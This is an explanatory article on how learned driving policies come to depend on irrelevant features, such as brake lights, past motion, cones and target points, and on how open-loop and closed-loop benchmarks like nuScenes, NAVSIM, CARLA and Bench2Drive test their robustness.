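# How driving policies come to depend on irrelevant features, and how their robustness is tested

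## What a driving policy sees, and what it should ignore

A driving policy is a function, learned from data, that turns what a car senses into what the car does next. Automated driving systems long relied instead on separate modules to detect objects, predict their movements and plan a path around them. In that design, a mistake in detection distorts every later step, as Hu, Liu and colleagues point out in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025). A learned policy replaces some or all of these modules with a neural network. ALVINN, which predates modern deep learning, mapped images of the road to steering commands. In 2016, PilotNet did the same on real roads with a network that had learned from human drivers.

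Most of what a car's cameras record, such as clouds, shop fronts and parked cars, is irrelevant to how the car should drive. The right action depends on a few facts about the lane and the nearby traffic. A policy has to learn from examples which parts of its input to use, and it often learns the wrong ones. The car may then brake or swerve for something harmless, or drive on towards a real obstacle because a familiar cue is missing.

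### Inputs, outputs and types of policy

Researchers call the car that the policy controls the ego vehicle. A policy typically receives images from one or more cameras (six to eight if they cover the full surroundings) and sometimes distance measurements from a laser scanner (LiDAR). Many policies also receive the ego status, meaning the ego vehicle's speed, acceleration and navigation command, such as "turn left at the next junction".

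Some policies output three numbers, for steering, throttle and brake. Others output a planned path, usually a list of (x, y) points that the car should reach at fixed future times, and a separate controller steers the car along it. According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), planned paths have become the dominant output, partly because a program can check a path against road edges and obstacles before the car follows it.

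An end-to-end planner is a model trained as a whole to turn sensor data into a planned path. Many such planners still have distinct internal parts. UniAD, a widely studied example, has stages for detection, tracking, mapping and prediction, all tuned during training to improve the final plan. These planners often represent each detected object or map element as a vector called an object query.

A privileged planner needs no perception because it works in a simulator, which supplies the true position of every object in place of sensor data. Much of this work uses CARLA, an open-source simulator in which a policy drives a virtual car through towns with other traffic. PlanT 2.0 (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025), a privileged planner built for CARLA, receives a list of boxes for vehicles, pedestrians, static objects, traffic lights and stop signs, together with a simple drawing of the road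 layout. No real car has such information, and CARLA's public competition bans it, but privileged planners are useful for diagnosis. Researchers can move or delete one box and see how the plan changes, which is much harder to do cleanly with camera images. And if a privileged planner swerves for an object in the wrong lane, a perception error cannot be the reason, since the planner had the object's exact position.

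A vision-language-action model starts from a large model pretrained on images and text and adds driving actions to its outputs. Hu and colleagues write the general form as a = H(F(x)), where x is the camera images, instructions and vehicle state, F is the pretrained model, and H converts F's internal representation into an action a. Some of these models output the path themselves. Others reason slowly in text or in internal codes and pass guidance to a faster conventional planner. Researchers hope that broad pretraining supplies knowledge about rare situations that is missing from driving data.

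### Two ways of training

In its simplest form, imitation learning trains a driving policy to match, as closely as possible, what an expert driver did in each recorded situation. The expert may be a person or a program. This method needs no definition of good driving, and recordings are plentiful. But the training objective favours any feature of the input that helps to predict the expert's action, whether or not it caused that action. The policy can therefore mistake a correlate or an effect of the action for its cause, which is called causal confusion. Imitation learning is also vulnerable to distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of training and those of use. New weather or a new city can cause such a shift, and so can the policy's own errors. A small steering error puts the car in a position that the expert rarely occupied, which makes the next prediction worse, and the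 errors compound.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The policy acts and receives a reward (for progress, say, with deductions for collisions), and training adjusts it to maximise the expected sum of γᵗrₜ over time, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Because the policy experiences the results of its own mistakes, it can learn to recover from them. However, the method needs a great many trials and a reward that captures good driving, and what works in a simulator may fail on a road. Much earlier work made training easier by using privileged planners, which receive the true state of the scene instead of images, as *CLEAR* (2026) notes, though some recent systems learn from images inside photorealistic reconstructions of real streets. Reward favours the use of features that affect outcomes, but irrelevant features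 such as clouds remain in the image, and a policy can still come to depend on regularities of the simulator, as it can on those of recorded driving.

### What counts as irrelevant

A nuisance feature is something in the input that does not affect which action is right in that situation. Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Agents*, give the idea a compact form. Let X be the situation, Y the correct path and f the true relation between them. A change ΔX is irrelevant if

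f(X + ΔX) = f(X) = Y.

A learned model f̂ is robust if it meets the same condition, f̂(X + ΔX) = f̂(X), for every irrelevant change. The condition on f describes the world and determines which changes are irrelevant, but the model's output can still change in response to them.

Whether an object matters to a driving decision depends on the whole situation, including where the object is relative to the car's planned path. If a traffic cone stands in the car's lane, the car must steer around it or stop. If the same cone stands in the next lane and the car plans to stay in its own, the car should drive as if the cone were absent. The cone becomes relevant again if the car then needs to change lanes. So nobody can draw up a fixed list of irrelevant objects and train a policy to ignore them.

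Objects also cannot always be judged one at a time. Suppose two pedestrians block the road. Removing either one leaves the right action unchanged, because the other is still in the way, but removing both clears the road. Roelofs and colleagues raise this case against methods that rank road users by deleting one at a time, and they asked people instead. Five labellers watched each recorded scene and marked every road user that might influence the driver, and a mark from any one of them was enough. About a quarter of the marked road users were marked by only one labeller, so the boundary of relevance is partly a matter of judgement. Requiring the action to stay exactly the same is also too strict in practice, because several paths may be equally good and a two-centimetre shift in a plan is not an error.

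Nuisance features in driving fall into three kinds, and each calls for its own tests.

Clouds, the angle of the light, the texture of a wall and the model of the car ahead all change the image without changing the road or the positions of other vehicles. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, argue that images from a self-driving car consist mostly of such detail. They count a feature as relevant only if it affects present or future reward, and they make this exact with the bisimulation metric, which measures the distance between situations by their rewards rather than their appearance. Some changes in weather are relevant by this standard. A policy should ignore a change from sun to light cloud, but it should slow the car down in dense fog, which reduces visibility.

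**Uninvolved objects** are real and often nearby but do not constrain the ego vehicle, such as a row of parked cars, a crowd standing on the pavement, or roadworks on the far side of the street. Most road users are uninvolved. In the recordings that Roelofs and colleagues labelled, on average only 13% of the road users in a scene had any influence on the car.

**Traces of past actions.** The ego vehicle's speed and recent path reveal what the driver has just been doing, and drivers usually keep doing the same thing from one moment to the next. A policy can therefore score well by continuing the recent motion instead of looking at the road. Speed is relevant to driving because a fast car needs more room to stop, but the policy should not use it to infer the previous decision and repeat it. For example, a car waiting at a red light has a speed of zero just before and just after the light turns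 green, so the policy needs to see the light to know when to go. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports a strong dependence on speed in VAD, an end-to-end planner that received ego status. Blank camera images barely worsened VAD's plans, while a false speed reading distorted them badly.

### Stability and response together

A policy that ignores the camera image meets the robustness condition perfectly, because no change to the image can affect it, but it can still drive badly. Li and colleagues included one in their comparison that holds the current speed and goes straight ahead. At the three-second mark, 15.7% of its planned paths had run into the road edge, compared with 3.6% for the published version of UniAD.

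A policy must therefore keep its action the same when a change in the scene doesn't affect the right action, and change its action correctly when the right action changes. Testing one of these abilities reveals little about the other. For this reason, Roelofs and colleagues deleted relevant road users as well as irrelevant ones, in separate tests, to check that the models responded at all.

The same policy can react to features it should ignore and miss hazards it should avoid. When Gerstenecker and colleagues moved a CARLA construction site from the ego lane to the opposite lane, PlanT 2.0 still planned a swerve around it. When they left the site in the ego lane but removed its cones, leaving only the large warning sign, the planner drove straight at the sign. The planner may have learned to swerve when it detected cones, largely regardless of whether anything blocked its path. Such a rule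 is a shortcut. It scores well on the training data by using a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the right action that does not hold when conditions change. Training the planner to ignore cones would have prevented the needless swerve but made the collision more likely.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the policy plans a path from the sensor data of a recorded drive, but the plan does not move the car. The tester measures how far the planned path lies from the path the human driver took. This distance, in metres, is called the displacement error. Testers using nuScenes, a widely used collection of recorded city drives, usually measure it at one, two and three seconds ahead and average the three values. A second measure, the collision rate, is the percentage of planned paths that would hit an obstacle.

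Such tests are quick and repeatable, and they use real images. But they don't show how a policy copes with its own errors, because the next recorded image always comes from where the human drove. They also penalise safe paths that differ from the human's. On easy data, they hardly distinguish a policy that uses its cameras from one that does not. The go-straight rule had an average displacement error of 0.83 m, smaller than the 1.03 m of a UniAD version without ego status. Li and colleagues found that 73.9% of nuScenes consists of driving straight ahead.

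In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions move the car and change what it sees next, so small errors can grow. In most simulators, other drivers also react to the car. Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank policies quite differently. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for seven methods and found a rank correlation of −0.36 between displacement error and closed-loop driving score, where a perfect predictor would give −1. UniAD had the smallest error but the second-lowest driving score. Seven methods are too few to exclude a moderate link, but a low displacement error is clearly poor evidence of good driving. NAVSIM, a benchmark between the two kinds, uses real recordings to score a four-second plan for collisions, road-edge violations and progress, while other road users follow their recorded paths whatever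 the plan. Its score predicted closed-loop driving score better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight methods.

CARLA's main measure is the driving score. The score for each route is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor that starts at 1 and falls with each infraction. The final score is the average over all routes, with a maximum of 100. Two versions of the penalty are in use. The older one is the product of a factor for each infraction: 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light. The newer one, in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, is 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ), where nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j and cⱼ is their weight: 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.70 for hitting a vehicle and 0.40 for running a red light.

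The CARLA team made the change because the older formula rewarded cars for giving up. Take a policy that hits another vehicle once in every fifth of a route:

| Share of route completed | Collisions | Older score | Newer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 12.0 | 11.8 |
| 40% | 2 | 14.4 | 16.7 |
| 60% | 3 | 13.0 | 19.4 |
| 80% | 4 | 10.4 | 21.1 |
| 100% | 5 | 7.8 | 22.2 |

This policy scores highest under the older formula if it parks after 40% of the route, whereas under the newer formula driving further always raises its score.

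The success rate is a simpler and stricter measure. It is the percentage of routes on which the car arrives in time without any traffic violation. A car that finishes a route after hitting one vehicle keeps 60 points of driving score under the older formula but counts as a failure for the success rate. Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark, reports both measures. It has 220 routes of about 150 metres, five for each of 44 traffic situations. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that Bench2Drive keeps the multiplied penalties but leaves slow driving out of the driving score and reports it separately as efficiency. One planner, Hydra-NeXt, scored 65.9 with the speed penalty and 73.9 under Bench2Drive's rules, so driving scores are comparable only when they are calculated with the same version of the formula.

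Leaving speed out of the score also hides mild dependence on irrelevant features. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) placed harmless objects beside simulated routes and scored seven learned policies by Bench2Drive's rules. PlanT 2.0 and the vision-language-action model SimLingo kept high scores on these routes, but both drove about 10% slower on average than on the same routes without the objects.

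## How a policy comes to copy traces of the driver's own actions

Traces of the driver's last action, such as the car's speed or a light on its dashboard, predict the next action so well that a policy may learn to copy them instead of responding to the road. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) showed how this happens.

### The brake light

"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" opens with an example of two neural networks of the same design, both trained on recordings of the same driver. Model A receives an image of the windscreen and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Model B receives the same image with the dashboard masked. Both match the driver closely on the recordings, but on the road only model B brakes for pedestrians. Model A drives worse despite having more information because it has learned to brake when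 the light is on, treating an effect of braking as its cause.

An example with invented numbers shows why training favours the light. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, and the driver brakes for ten pedestrians, holding the brake for 50 frames each time. The light shows what the driver did one frame earlier, so it is wrong for one frame each time the driver presses or releases the brake, which is 20 frames in all. The rule "brake if the light is on" therefore matches the driver in 98% of frames. The rule "brake if a pedestrian is in the road" matches in only 90%, because the network's view of pedestrians is noisy.

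If the two cues err independently, they disagree in about 116 frames, and the light is right in 98 of those. A network that can use both cues therefore makes the fewest errors by always following the light and ignoring the pedestrian.

On the road, the car starts with the light off, so the policy does not brake. The light therefore stays off, and the car drives past all ten pedestrians without slowing. With the less accurate pedestrian rule, the car would have braked, though jerkily.

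### Causes, correlates and interventions

De Haan and colleagues explain the fault with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The previous scene and the previous action both influence what the car observes now. A pedestrian who was in the road a moment ago is probably still there, and a brake pressed a moment ago has switched on the light. The same past also influences the present action, since a driver who was braking for a pedestrian usually goes on braking. Some present observations, such as the pedestrian, also have an arrow to the present action, but the light does not. The light and the braking occur together because the same past influences both, and statisticians call such a shared cause a confounder.

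An intervention separates the two by setting a variable from outside, regardless of what would normally determine it. In the graph, this deletes the arrows into the variable and leaves the arrows out of it. The notation do(X) means that X is set rather than merely observed. In the invented recording, the probability of braking given that the light is on, p(brake | light on), is 98%. If a mechanic wires the light to stay on, the driver still brakes only for pedestrians, so p(brake | do(light on)) is 50%, the same as it would be with the light wired off.

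Handing the controls to a policy has a similar effect, because the policy's actions, rather than the expert's, then determine whether the light is on. De Haan and colleagues model this distribution shift as an intervention on the observations. They prove that, under mild assumptions, a model that predicts the expert's action correctly under every intervention must have the right causal graph.

Low error on held-out recordings is no evidence of that. The same expert produced those recordings, so the light and the braking occur together in them as they do in the training data, and the policy that follows the light scores 98% again.

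Closer analysis of the recordings may not help either. One standard test checks whether an input adds information about the action once the previous state and action are known. De Haan and colleagues tried it on MountainCar, a simple control task in which a weak car must rock its way out of a valley. They had added the previous action to the input as a nuisance variable. Taken alone, the two true causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information about the expert's action, and the nuisance variable carried 0.654. Once the previous state and action were known, all three fell below 0.03 bits, because the present state follows almost entirely from them. The test would therefore have rejected the true causes along with the nuisance variable.

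### Experiments in games and simulated driving

The main experiments, in MountainCar, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown, also added the previous action to the policy's input. In the Atari games, it appeared as a small number on the screen. For comparison, policies of the same design were trained on the same demonstrations without the previous action. Both groups predicted the expert's actions with almost no error on held-out data. As the number of demonstrations grew, the policies without the previous action approached the expert's score, while those with it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the policy given this number had the lower held-out error but played worse.

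These experiments added the misleading cue on purpose. De Haan and colleagues also give an example where it arose naturally, reproducing results from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Dequan Wang et al., 2019). Two policies of the same design drove in the video game Grand Theft Auto V from overhead images, and one of them also received the car's recent path. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts held-out data, so lower is better.

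| Input | Perplexity | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The policy with history predicted the recordings better but drove about half as far. Its collision count varied widely (6.49 ± 5.72), so the size of the difference in collisions is uncertain, but it did worse on all three driving measures.

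### Searching for the right inputs

De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to test which inputs the policy should use. If the input consists of n variables and each may or may not be a cause, there are 2ⁿ possible subsets. Rather than train a policy for each subset, they train one network for all of them. At every training step, the program draws a random subset G, written as a string of n ones and zeros, and sets the inputs outside it to zero. The network receives the masked inputs together with G, so that it can tell a missing input from one whose value happens to be zero. In symbols,

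π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G]),

where f is the network, ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and the square brackets join them. Once trained, the network acts as a different policy for each G. One setting gives a policy that sees only the brake light, and another gives a policy that sees only the pedestrian.

The recordings are not enough to determine which policy is right, so the method then gathers new evidence. If an expert is available, the method runs a mixture of the policies, finds the situations where they disagree most, and asks the expert what to do there. One such situation would be a pedestrian in the road while the light is off. If no expert is available, the method samples a subset of the inputs, lets the policy for that subset drive a whole episode, and records the total reward. After each episode, it uses linear regression to estimate how much each input raises or lowers the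 reward, and then favours the helpful inputs when sampling the next subset. Finally, it keeps the most probable subset.

On MountainCar and Hopper, trial runs found the true causes within tens of episodes. Hiding inputs at random during training, without the search, helped less. Expert queries also worked on these two tasks and required far fewer queries than DAgger, a widely used method in which an expert repeatedly labels the situations a policy gets into. DAgger needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards. On the Atari games, trial runs improved all three policies, but expert queries did not work.

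The method scales badly to camera images because a pixel is not a cause of anything the driver does. The same pixel may show a pedestrian in one frame and sky in the next, so switching it on or off doesn't test a sensible hypothesis. The method needs disentangled inputs, where each variable stands for one factor in the scene. For the Atari games, de Haan and colleagues trained another network to compress each frame into 30 or 50 such variables, and the policies lost some performance. A street scene is much harder to compress, and a network that learns to rebuild the whole picture may drop a distant traffic light that covers only a few pixels. Even in MountainCar, a small problem with three inputs, the reward after expert queries fell from −140 to −165 when the researchers mixed the inputs with a random rotation.

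The number of subsets is a further obstacle. Thirty variables give about a billion subsets, and the 128 that Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021) used to encode a driving scene give about 3 × 10³⁸. In *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, they argue that this exponential growth makes the method impractical for driving. The criticism is only partly fair, because the regression fits one weight per input and never scores every subset. But it assumes that the inputs contribute independently, and the single network must still produce sensible actions for any subset. Trial drives on a public road are also a poor way to compare policies, since some candidates will never brake.

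### Cars that stay stopped and policies that repeat themselves

Causal confusion soon appeared in more realistic driving. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained policies in CARLA that received one camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command. Some of the cars stopped at a traffic light and never moved again. In the recordings, a stationary car nearly always stays stationary in the next frame, so the policy learned to link low speed with not accelerating. They named this the inertia problem. The speed reading can cause it even without past images.

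The share of inertia failures rose with the amount of training data. An episode counted as an inertia failure if the car stood still for at least eight seconds before time ran out. Extra hours of ordinary driving add many more frames of waiting and only a few of setting off. Most of the study's best results came from policies trained on 10 hours of driving, although others were trained on 50 and 100.

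A policy needs the car's speed to determine whether to accelerate or brake, so Codevilla and colleagues could not simply withhold it. They trained the network to also predict the speed from the image, so that it would learn visual signs of how fast the car should be moving. In an unfamiliar town with unfamiliar weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, though some cars still failed to restart.

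Samsami and colleagues point out that using more throttle makes a policy less likely to get stuck through inertia but more likely to hit other cars, so they add the two failure rates together. Using recordings alone, their method tested whether the past values of each of its 128 variables helped to predict the speed. It chose two variables as the causes of speed and used only those. The test identifies causes only if the variables include every important influence on the speed. In CARLA, the method reduced inertia failures by more than 75% and collisions by more than 30% compared with earlier methods.

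Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, described the fault more generally as the copycat problem. They expect it to occur when an expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the policy can easily recover the last action from its inputs. In their example, again a car at a red light, a policy that always repeats the previous action matches the driver in every frame except the one in which the driver sets off, but it would never move on the road.

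To detect copying, one study measured how well a small network could predict a policy's next action from its previous nine. On all six simulated robot tasks, the imitators' actions were more predictable than the expert's. On the Hopper task, the prediction error was 0.00107 for the imitator and 0.00860 for the expert. One walking robot fell over because its right knee kept repeating the same movement.

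Wen and colleagues then trained the policy against a second network whose task was to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features. They penalised only information about the previous action that did not help predict the next one. In Hopper, this made the policy about ten times worse at predicting the expert's actions on held-out data, but raised its reward from 293 to 683. The method brought no significant improvement with image inputs.

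### Why a policy needs some history

A single camera image shows where the car ahead is, but not whether it is pulling away or braking. It also doesn't show a cyclist who has just disappeared behind a van. Wen and colleagues' own results support the use of history. They hid the velocities from their robots, and in five of the six tasks, policies that saw two successive observations did better than policies that saw only one, despite the copying. In one task the reward rose from −38 to 820. Shao (2025) argues in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* that a policy should use history when important variables are hidden, provided that training limits causal confusion.

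Designers of driving systems still have to choose whether to use past frames. *End-to-end Autonomous Vehicle Following System using Monocular Fisheye Camera* (2025) describes a car that follows the vehicle in front. Adding the two previous frames caused such severe causal confusion that the planner was unusable in closed-loop driving, but a single frame gave it no information about the speed of other vehicles. Some planners use history more selectively. Guan and colleagues cite BridgeAD, which connects past predictions and plans to the object queries for future planning instead of blending all past frames.

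### Whether history still hurts

Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, tested whether the problem arose because the early studies used modest datasets. They used a simulated robot arm and a constant supply of newly generated demonstrations. The policies received exact positions instead of images, which ruled out perception errors. Policies that also saw the previous 24 states predicted the demonstrations more accurately, yet they could perform worse at the task. More data of the same kind therefore does not necessarily fix the problem. Park and Levine offer two explanations and do not decide between them. The policy may be copying its last action, or the larger input may make it more likely to meet something unfamiliar.

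In *BPP*, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) give evidence that unfamiliar histories are the cause. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and skilled demonstrators produce only a narrow range of them. A robot that fumbles three times before it grasps a spoon has a history that no demonstration contains. In one experiment, a simulated robot had to enter a seven-digit code, and the researchers trained its network to count the buttons it had pressed, which was exactly the information it needed. The count became more accurate on expert recordings, but on the robot's own attempts, the count's accuracy fell from 86% to 18% and the success rate from 56% to 19%. Giving the policy only a few key moments, such as each button press, worked better. On real robots, this approach had a 70% higher success rate than the best alternative.

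Copying also depends on the type of policy. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, repeated the predictability test on robot tasks. Policies that output a single best guess copied too much, as in the 2020 test. Diffusion policies, which build an action by gradually refining random noise, made too little use of past actions. Training them to reproduce past actions as well as predict future ones tripled their average success rate when they were given long histories.

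Later work has not fully confirmed that remedy. The policies in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) also learned to predict past actions, but longer histories did not always help them. Part of Torne and colleagues' gain came from training the image-processing layers on short histories and then freezing them. Sobol Mark and colleagues found that the same step made their policies much worse. History can therefore help or hurt robot policies, depending on training details that researchers do not yet understand well.

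Recent evidence still suggests that driving policies rely heavily on past motion. Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, took real recordings from Waymo, a robotaxi company, and kept the first second of each but changed the destination. A planner trained by imitation reached the original destination in 51% of scenes and the new one in 21%. The planner had been following its most probable path regardless of the destination. When they let it follow whichever of its six candidate paths ended nearest the goal, it reached the new destination in 31% of scenes. Copying could explain the drop, but so could a lack of practice at the rarer turns and lane changes. Adding reinforcement learning raised completion to 50%, but collisions increased from 16% to 22% and departures from the road from 9% to 27%.

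Large pretrained models are affected too. In *EgoDyn-Bench* (2026), vision-language models answered questions about a car's own motion better when given its trajectory as data, but they then made little use of the images.

In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) examined Alpamayo-1.5, a vision-language-action model that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. Removing the record of the car's past motion changed the planned distance along the road about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. The cameras' influence relative to the motion record was much greater for steering. Part of this imbalance is legitimate, since any planner must know the car's speed to work out how far it will travel in the next few seconds.

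Cercola and colleagues' tests with obstacles are stronger evidence of a fault. In simulated scenes with a stationary obstacle in the lane, 58.1% of the planned paths ran into it. A simple classifier could detect the obstacle almost perfectly from the model's internal representation of the images, so the information needed to avoid it was present. In closed-loop tests built from real recordings, they made the vehicle ahead stop in 24 scenes where only braking could prevent a collision. The car slowed by about 2 m/s compared with runs in which the other vehicle drove on, but it still hit the stopped vehicle in 13 scenes. Without changing the model's weights, they then added a term that pushed each plan away from the obstacle's exact position as the model generated it. With this term, the car hit none of the stopped vehicles. The model could therefore plan a stop, but the obstacle information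 in its representation had too little effect on the car's speed.

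## How objects and places become false triggers

The brake light misled a policy because it was an effect of braking, but an object outside the car can mislead a policy without being a cause or an effect of the driver's action. Roadworks put cones beside the road and also force drivers to change lane, so cones and lane changes appear together in recordings. A policy can then learn to change lane in response to cones. A place can become a trigger in the same way. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a planner that slows down near a particular building because drivers in the recordings often did.

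### Confounding by context

The roadworks are a confounder here, since they cause both the cones and the lane change. Let S be what the policy sees (cones or no cones), Y the driver's action, and C the context (roadworks or an ordinary road). The causal graph has one arrow from C to S and another from C to Y. Imitation learning fits P(Y | S), the probability of the action given what is in view. Part of that probability reflects any effect that S has on Y. The rest comes through the "backdoor path", which runs from S back to C and then forward to Y. The backdoor adjustment removes this second part:

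P(Y | do(S)) = Σ_c P(Y | S, C = c) P(C = c).

The formula treats roadworks and ordinary roads separately, then averages the two results according to how common each context is overall.

Suppose 20% of 1,000 recorded scenes contain roadworks. Cones are in view in 90% of the roadworks scenes and in 5% of the others, where a crew may have left them behind. The expert changes lane in 90% of the roadworks scenes and 5% of the others, whether or not cones are in view.

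| Context | Cones in view | Scenes | Lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadworks | Yes | 180 | 162 |
| Roadworks | No | 20 | 18 |
| Ordinary road | Yes | 40 | 2 |
| Ordinary road | No | 760 | 38 |

The expert changes lanes in 164 of the 220 scenes with cones (about 75%) but in only 7% of the scenes without them. The rule "change lanes if there are cones" matches the expert in 89% of all scenes, so training rewards it.

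Now suppose someone places cones in every scene and changes nothing else. The probability of a lane change is then 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.22. Removing the cones from every scene also gives 0.22. The cones therefore have no effect on the expert. The whole gap between 75% and 7% comes from the roadworks, so a good policy would respond to the closed lane itself.

The adjustment requires labels for the context, and recordings rarely label everything that influenced the driver. *CausalVAD* (2026), a training method, uses a learned stand-in for the hidden context. The adjustment also needs examples of every combination of object and context. If all roadworks had cones and no other place did, two rows of the table would be empty, and more data of the same kind could not separate the effect of the cones from that of the roadworks.

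### The construction site in PlanT 2.0

Researchers can test directly what a trained planner depends on by editing a scene. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) describes a test that adds a single object to an empty road, so no other object can explain a change in the plan.

Deleting a cone from a camera image means filling in the road and shadows behind it, and a planner may react to flaws in the filled-in area. PlanT 2.0 avoids this problem because it receives boxes instead of images. It also drives well enough for its errors to be informative. It scored 92.4 on Bench2Drive, compared with 97.0 for PDM-Lite, the rule-based program it learned to imitate.

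PlanT 2.0 swerved for a construction site in the opposite lane but drove straight toward a warning sign with no cones. In a third test, Gerstenecker and colleagues moved the construction site to the right, beside the road, and the planner swerved again.

Training did little to make the planner's behavior depend on whether anything blocked its path. The only static objects in its input came from construction scenarios, so its training data included no cones without roadworks, and every site had cones behind the warning sign. Gerstenecker and colleagues later confirmed in closed-loop tests that the planner depended on cones. In the same tests, another planner, TransFuser++, failed when they removed the warning sign instead.

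### Shortcuts from a predictable expert

PlanT 2.0 had also memorised the shape of the lane change. It planned a sound path when the car started at a moderate distance from the construction site. When the researchers moved the car closer, the path did not turn more sharply, so it hit the obstacle. PDM-Lite changes lane along almost the same curve every time, so the training data contained few alternatives.

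Another shortcut was based on the car's own rotation. The researchers placed the car behind an obstacle, with oncoming traffic that made overtaking unsafe, and rotated it by increasing amounts. In all four scenarios tested, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed once the car was turned about 10 to 15 degrees. PDM-Lite starts to turn out only when the road is clear, so in the recordings a turned car meant a clear road. Like the brake light, the rotation results from a decision the expert has already made. Training on slightly shifted and rotated positions weakened the shortcut but did not remove it.

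The planner had no direct reading of its own speed. In early experiments, adding one caused so much causal confusion that performance fell. Without one, the planner seems to have inferred its speed from the speed limit. With a pedestrian crossing ahead, it planned to stop closer to the pedestrian at a limit of 100 or 120 km/h than at 50 km/h, as if a higher limit meant a faster car and a longer braking distance. A car that was already moving slowly could therefore stop braking, or even accelerate, to match the familiar pattern.

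A false trigger can also depend on the layout of a place. In one CARLA scenario, a parked car pulls out in front of the ego vehicle. The arrangement of parked cars appears only in this scenario, and PlanT 2.0 learned to slow down before the car moved. But CARLA times the manoeuvre according to the ego vehicle's speed, so braking early delayed the manoeuvre and created a situation absent from training. When the parked car was less than six metres away, the planner ignored it and planned to drive at 36 km/h.

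### Whether the data or the design is at fault

Gerstenecker and colleagues attribute the shortcuts mainly to the data, in which the expert always behaves the same way and the scenarios vary too little. Planners with other designs would encounter the same regularities if they learned from the same recordings. The researchers recommend more kinds of obstacle, more varied expert paths and wider safety margins. The wider margins are needed because the expert, PDM-Lite, passes so close to obstacles that a small error by a planner imitating it causes a collision.

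Some of their results support this view. Retraining PlanT 2.0 without the drawing of the road layout left its Bench2Drive score about the same (93.3, compared with 92.4), which suggests that a planner can handle many of these scenarios without knowing the shape of the road. Leaving the test town's recordings out of training more than halved its score on CARLA's long validation routes, from 28.6 to 13.4 on a version of the driving score that adjusts infractions for distance. Unfamiliarity with the town probably explains part of the drop, but the town had supplied almost 40% of the training data, so the loss of variety may explain the rest.

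The case is incomplete because the researchers did not train a planner on more varied data to see whether the shortcuts disappeared. Design also affects how well the planner drives. The researchers tried nine ways of representing and generating the planned path with the same data, and scores on the validation routes ranged from 7.4 to 28.6. Some collisions with roadside fences also resulted from the design, because PlanT 2.0 received no information about fences. But these results concern driving quality in general and do not show that a different design would remove a shortcut.

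### Steering towards the target point

The way planners follow a route provides clearer evidence about design. Many CARLA planners receive target points, which are positions in the centre of the lane that the car should pass through, spaced about 30 metres apart on average. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) investigated why such planners stayed on their routes so well, even though they had learned from fixed recordings and their steering errors should have compounded.

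Jaeger and colleagues trained two versions of TransFuser, a planner that uses a camera and LiDAR. One was given target points and the other simple commands, such as "turn right". The version with target points completed 84% of its routes on average and never strayed far from them, while the version with commands completed 56% and left the route 0.86 times per kilometre. When the researchers forced a car with target points out of its lane, it planned a path towards the nearest target point.

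The expert's path always passes through the target points, so a policy that steers towards them fits the recorded driving. This shortcut brings a drifting car back to the centre of its lane when a point is near, but if the next point lies beyond a bend, the car cuts the corner and enters the oncoming lane. In one such case, TransFuser's internal map of the road was quite accurate, but its planned path did not follow it.

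Jaeger and colleagues suspected that collisions with fixed objects came from a step that averaged the network's features over the whole scene, which lost the features' positions. They replaced this step with a transformer decoder, which keeps the positions, and these collisions fell from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. Training on shifted and rotated views reduced them further, to 0.10.

Later planners still show the shortcut. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) found it in TransFuser++, the planner from the 2023 work. The car steered sharply towards a target point in the next lane, ignoring the traffic, and did the same when the point lay inside an obstacle. They identified two causes: a single point gives no information about how to reach it, and the network received the point only after processing the scene, through a small final layer that gave the point too much influence.

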